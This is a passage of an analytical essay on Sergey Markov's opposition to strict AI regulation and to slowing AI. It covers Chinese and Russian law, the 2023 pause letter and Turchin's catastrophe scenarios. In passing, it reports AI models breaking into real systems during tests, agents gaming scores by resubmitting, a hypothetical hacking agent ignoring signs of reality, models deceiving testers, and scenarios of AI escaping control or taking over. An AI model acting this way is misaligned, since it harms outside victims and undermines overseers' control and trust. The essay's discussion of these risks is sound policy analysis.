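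**China.** Markov admires the Chinese rules because, he says, they set out goals and priorities with almost no sanctions beyond blocking a service that fails to correct violations. The rules are stricter than he describes. The 2023 measures on generative AI refer to the penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws, including heavy fines, and many public services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. He is right that the drafters wanted to protect development, since they exempted research that companies do not offer to the public and dropped a specific fine from the draft.

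**Russia.** Markov considers the Russian approach close to the American one, but with a larger role for self-regulation, in which an industry body sets rules for its own members. His example is the AI Alliance, whose members commit to common standards. He calls this model potentially viable, and suggests that state-accredited bodies could eventually issue licences in fields that need stricter control. He does not mention that Sberbank helped to found the Alliance in 2019. Self-regulation can react faster than parliament and draws on people who know the technology, but a customer with a complaint against Sberbank would have good reason to want someone other than the Alliance to judge it. The AI Alliance's *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025) is more favourable to regulation than Markov is, and credits regulation with making developers consider safety, transparency and responsibility.

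Russia fits his description less well now than it did at the time of the interview. Federal Law 243-FZ, adopted on 26 July 2026, covers large general-purpose models with more than a billion parameters, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) gives Sberbank's GigaChat as an example. A model's parameters are mostly the entries in the matrices it multiplies, so the law's scope depends partly on the size of those matrices.

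The law is lenient so far. The first draft covered the whole AI market, but the final version dropped the detailed rules on liability, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), and the government has not yet set penalties. Markov's view had support from the head of the central bank, Elvira Nabiullina, who in May called overregulation the main AI risk, as Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026) reported. The digital ministry nonetheless plans to become the single centre for AI safety, according to CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026).

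Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the law also leaves out computer vision, traditional machine learning and applied algorithms. The law covers the models Markov builds, but it would therefore not cover face recognition, a typical loan-scoring program or a system like Horizon, which are sources of the harms he considers real.

### Risks without a sector

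Rules for particular fields work well when the harm occurs within one field. A bank regulator can inspect loan decisions, and an aviation authority can test airport gates. But the same general-purpose model may write software and answer questions about viruses. If it helps someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, that person might not work for a licensed company, so revoking a licence would not be an option. A fault from the model's training can also affect hospitals, banks and government offices at once, while each regulator sees only the effects in its own field.

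Such faults have already caused harm outside any one sector. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents that had occurred during security tests. In the cases Anthropic described, its models broke into real outside systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet. The developer was responsible for the tests, and the victims could have been in any industry. Faegre Drinker reported the incidents together with a call from the head of Google DeepMind for a dedicated body to oversee the most advanced models.

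This is a good reason to regulate the largest developers directly, which doesn't require a single law covering every use of AI. The American state laws apply to a handful of companies and leave loans to financial regulators. Markov's scheme could do something similar if he counted training the most powerful models as an activity that needs a licence. Someone independent of the developers would still have to check their safety tests, and an alliance that the developers founded is poorly placed to do that.

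## Whether slowing AI is the greater danger: Markov and Russian-language writers who fear catastrophe

Markov objects to strict rules on AI both because he thinks officials don't understand the technology and because he sees danger in slowing it down. In the interview with Наука и инновации, Komarova brought up *poka-yoke*, the Japanese manufacturing practice of designing a process so that workers cannot make certain mistakes. Markov answered that risk analysis has to examine every scenario. He said people often discuss AI getting out of control, but nobody discusses what might happen to a society that deliberately slowed AI down. He called such a slowdown a "collective lobotomy" and thought humanity might not survive it.

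### The argument, step by step

Markov makes his case over two answers and never lays it out formally. Put in order, it looks like this:

1. Technology keeps increasing the harm people can do. In the nineteenth century, someone who wanted to destroy humanity could at most have collected all the world's gunpowder and blown it up. The twentieth century added nuclear weapons, and biotechnology now has considerable destructive potential too.
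2. People's ability to manage this power grows more slowly. Biological evolution cannot keep up with science, and culture and institutions can only partly make up the difference without technical help.
3. AI provides that help, because it is a set of tools that extends human intelligence.
4. A society that deliberately slows AI will therefore be "intellectually disarmed" when some other catastrophe threatens it.

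Markov concludes that halting progress is impossible and would be extremely dangerous, like braking sharply at enormous speed. He thinks people can achieve balanced, sustainable development, but only with AI.

Markov is right about the history and right to worry about slow institutions, but people who want to slow AI start from the same two observations. If power is growing faster than the ability to manage it, adding another powerful technology could make things worse. Markov can avoid this conclusion only if AI increases people's ability to cope more than their ability to do harm, and he asserts this without arguing for it.

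His nuclear example also weakens his argument. He says a complex system of checks, controls and safety rules made nuclear weapons less likely to destroy the world. Much of that system consisted of agreements to hold back. Governments banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, agreed in 1968 to stop the weapons spreading, and later cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000. Markov could fairly reply that these treaties restricted bombs and not physics, but that suggests a way to restrict the most dangerous AI systems without restricting the rest of the field.

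### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known proposal to slow AI was much narrower than the halt Markov describes. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, during which experts would agree on common safety rules. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They also said they did not want to pause AI development in general.

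More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had signed the letter within a week (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). By September the number had passed 30,000, but no pause had followed. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". He said he had never expected the letter to stop them.

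T-Invariant's *Letter from Billionaires* (2023) collected reactions from four Russian-speaking commentators, all of them hostile. Andrey Sebrant, a marketing director at the technology company Yandex, advised readers to look at who had signed before analysing the text. He pointed out that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute and that Musk had fallen out with OpenAI. Anton Kuznetsov, a philosopher at Moscow State University, thought the letter was really meant to convince investors that nothing mattered more than AI.

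The suspicion about Musk had some basis, since he set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Федорова (2024), in *Боязнь искусственного интеллекта*, also noted that his fears had not stopped him from competing in AI. But thousands of other people signed without owning an AI company, and we can't judge from Musk's motives whether a pause would have made anyone safer. Sebrant's employer was also building language models, so he had much the same kind of stake as Markov.

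Elena Bunina, a mathematician who used to run Yandex, came closer to Markov's argument. She told T-Invariant that a freeze would drive the work underground, where people would use it for harm, and that it would end the effort to agree on ethical principles. The writer Vladimir Gubailovsky thought that nobody could stop the development of language models, whoever signed.

T-Invariant's *Fear and trembling* gives a more specific reason to doubt that anyone could enforce a pause. Satellites can see the uranium mines and plutonium plants that nuclear inspectors deal with, whereas an AI system in its early stages needs little power and is easy to hide. This is a serious problem for a ban on all AI research, but less of one for a pause on the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips and as much electricity as a town. Markov himself complains that a few companies dominate electronics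 and that Western states are tightening export controls. These obstacles for Sberbank also show that governments can slow AI development in particular places when they want to.

### What a delay would cost

Markov is right that slowing a technology can kill people. Germany began closing its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and burned more coal to replace them. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the switch caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution. Markov warns against overlooking deaths like these, as most people who campaigned against reactors probably did.

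Markov is wrong that nobody examines the harm of slowing down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. He reasoned that the universe will stay habitable for billions of years, so a late start loses very little. But humanity has to survive the delay, and Markov's argument is about what could happen during it.

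A rough calculation can compare the two dangers. Let *b* be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from everything except AI, and *s* the share of that risk that advanced AI would remove. A delay of *D* years then adds a risk of about *s* × *b* × *D*, so it improves humanity's chances only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI at about 10%. His figures for everything else, mostly engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, add up to about 9%, or 0.09% a year if spread evenly. The table assumes that advanced AI would immediately remove all of this non-AI risk, which is the assumption most favourable to Markov.

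| Length of delay | Reduction in AI risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.045 percentage points |
| 5 years | 0.45 points |
| 50 years | 4.5 points |
| 100 years | 9 points |

On these numbers, a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to just under 9.96%. A century-long halt would have to remove nearly all of that risk. Markov's argument is therefore strong against a permanent halt but weak against the pause people proposed in 2023.

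Markov would presumably reject Ord's 10%, since he thinks an intelligence explosion cannot happen. If the risk from AI were only 0.1%, a six-month pause would have to remove almost half of it, which is a lot to expect. So his argument against slowing down depends on his argument that an explosion cannot happen. A pause might also achieve nothing if companies used it to buy chips and then trained even larger models. The table also leaves out people who would die of diseases that faster research might have cured.

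Some proposals to slow AI have no fixed end. In October 2025, two months before Markov's interview appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That could take decades, so the signatories should answer Markov's question about the other dangers. Even so, the ban would leave existing models in use, and developers could go on building specialised systems for medicine or vaccine design. "Lobotomy" is a misleading word for this, because the ban would only stop developers from building something that does not yet exist.

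Biologists have tried a short, targeted delay in one of the fields that worries Markov. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, at Asilomar in California, they agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume, and by 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by modified bacteria. AI developers would find this harder to copy, because the biologists were a small academic community with little money at stake. But the episode shows that a research field can stop briefly without serious damage to its progress.

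### Whether AI arms the defenders

Markov says AI plays "on our side" against other technological threats, but in computer security it helps both attackers and defenders. Tobias Adrian and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund wrote in May 2026, in a passage reproduced in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, that AI is changing how the financial system deals with its vulnerabilities while also amplifying the threats. They warned that extreme losses from an attack could leave institutions short of funding and disrupt wider markets. The example is relevant to Markov, who works for a bank.

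The same model can find a software flaw for a programmer who wants to fix it or an attacker who wants to exploit it. Defenders have the advantage of being able to search their code before they release it. But they then have to write a fix and get every customer to install it, while an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't. It isn't obvious which side gains more overall. But if only law-abiding companies slowed down, attackers would catch up, and supporters of a pause most need to answer this version of Markov's argument.

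In biology, defenders are often held back less by a lack of intelligence than by slow manufacturing and public distrust. Moderna designed its coronavirus vaccine within two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. Russia also developed a vaccine quickly, but the *Russian x-risks newsletter winter 2020-2021* reported that only about four million people out of more than 140 million had received a dose by the end of February 2021. Factories were slow, and many people refused the vaccine. In Moscow anyone could get it at a shopping centre, yet only around 5% had done so. Better AI might have sped up the trials or the manufacturing, but it isn't clear that it would have persuaded Muscovites to trust the vaccine.

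### Turchin's catastrophes

Alexey Turchin, who wrote that newsletter, is a Moscow researcher on global catastrophes and a transhumanist, meaning he wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. He wrote *Футурология. XXI век: бессмертие или глобальная катастрофа?* ("Futurology. The 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe?", 2013) with Mikhail Batin, who runs a foundation for extending human life. Turchin is an awkward opponent for Markov because he wants the benefits of advanced technology at least as much as Markov does.

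Markov doesn't mention Turchin or the 2023 letter in his interview. He was due to speak on a panel about the risks and benefits of AGI in October 2023, but HSE University's *Strong AI* gives only the list of participants, which does not include Turchin. How the two men would respond to each other has to be inferred by comparing what they wrote separately.

*Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* (2017) has five authors, including Turchin, Batin and a Sergey Markov who is very probably the same man. The paper discusses how AI could help people live longer, first with existing specialised systems and eventually, more speculatively, with a superintelligence. It also suggests that a superintelligence that grew out of medical AI might be safer than one that grew out of military AI. Markov can consistently accept that a superintelligence is possible and doubt that there will be an intelligence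 explosion, but accepting the possibility makes it harder to treat the whole subject as science fiction.

Turchin's fears do not depend on an intelligence explosion either. His 2018 paper with the engineer David Denkenberger, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sorts several dozen scenarios by how capable the AI is. Some happen long before any system can improve itself, such as an intelligent computer virus attacking the machines a modern society relies on. Others happen while an AI is escaping from its developers, or after it has taken control and begun pursuing a badly chosen goal. Markov's argument from physical limits, even if correct, would not rule out the early scenarios.

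In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), Turchin, Denkenberger and Brian Green asked what would protect the world from every dangerous AI, including any built by careless people. Making one company's model safe is only a local solution, since another company can still build a dangerous one. They sorted the global solutions into four groups: banning AGI, using the first superintelligence to prevent others, having many AI systems police one another, and merging people with AI. One idea they considered was an "AI Nanny", a system that watches for dangerous AI projects but cannot improve itself.

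Three of the four groups rely on advanced AI for protection, as Markov does. But Turchin regards building an AI that can be trusted with this as an unsolved problem, while Markov assumes it will be a tool. Turchin does pay attention to the threats Markov accuses people of ignoring. The same issue of his newsletter covers bird flu among farm workers in southern Russia, a false missile alarm at a NATO base in Germany and the theft of equipment from the aircraft meant to carry Russia's leaders in a nuclear war. It also reports that Sberbank planned an AI institute with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as its honorary scientific director.

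### Karelov and the race between states

Sergey Karelov, who writes the Telegram channel Малоизвестное интересное, has worried about what governments will do with AI. He contributed to *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2018), a working paper of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. He wrote about "AI nationalism", in which states treat AI as a strategic asset and compete for it, and about the nationalisation he expected to follow.

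The unsigned introduction to the Council's working paper rejects apocalyptic fears as groundless but takes an arms race seriously. It places military AI in a "grey zone" of international law, unlike nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which treaties cover. It also expresses doubt that humanitarian concerns will restrain states when they could get a better weapon.

A race of this kind supports Markov's view that nobody will stop AI, and it gives each country a reason to fear slowing down alone. It also undermines his claim that AI is on "our side". The United States, China and Russia each want AI partly as protection against the others, so what makes one of them safer may threaten the rest. Markov speaks of humanity's intellectual powers as if humanity would use them together. Treaties could help countries cooperate, as they did with nuclear weapons. Governments usually need years to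 negotiate treaties, and a slower race would give them more time.

### Who holds the tool

Markov's whole argument depends on the assumption that AI will remain a tool that people control. Turchin disputes this. Russia's leaders have made the same assumption as Markov. At Sberbank's AI conference in December 2020, the bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, asked Vladimir Putin whether machines might one day dominate people. Putin replied that people would control the machines, and compared AI to nuclear energy, whose use depends on human decisions.

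People sometimes give up that control because a machine is faster. In 2018, Шефтелович noted in the Council's working paper that short-range air-defence systems already left the human operator out of the decision, because people react too slowly to stop an incoming missile. People still choose the goal of such a system and decide when to switch it on. Cases are harder when a system pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted.

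Chen and colleagues caught research agents doing this on a small scale, resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by luck. In a more serious case, a company could test an agent's hacking skills, tell it that every system it meets is simulated, and mistakenly leave it connected to the internet. The agent might then ignore signs that a network is real, break in and carry on with its task.

Markov could fairly point out that people would have set the task, given the agent false information and left the connection open. This would not resemble a machine uprising. But the agent, unlike a hammer, would have misjudged its situation and acted on the mistake, even though nobody using it meant any harm. The possibility of such cases is a reason to doubt that AI is simply a tool, but not to expect it to take over.

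Developers can also slow down in a much smaller way than the signatories of 2023 asked. A company whose finished model deceived its testers could hold that model back and go on training others. Its customers would keep the models they already had, so nobody would be intellectually disarmed. But the company would set the standard and judge the result itself. Holding back a release would also do nothing about damage a model caused during testing, as in the imagined break-in.
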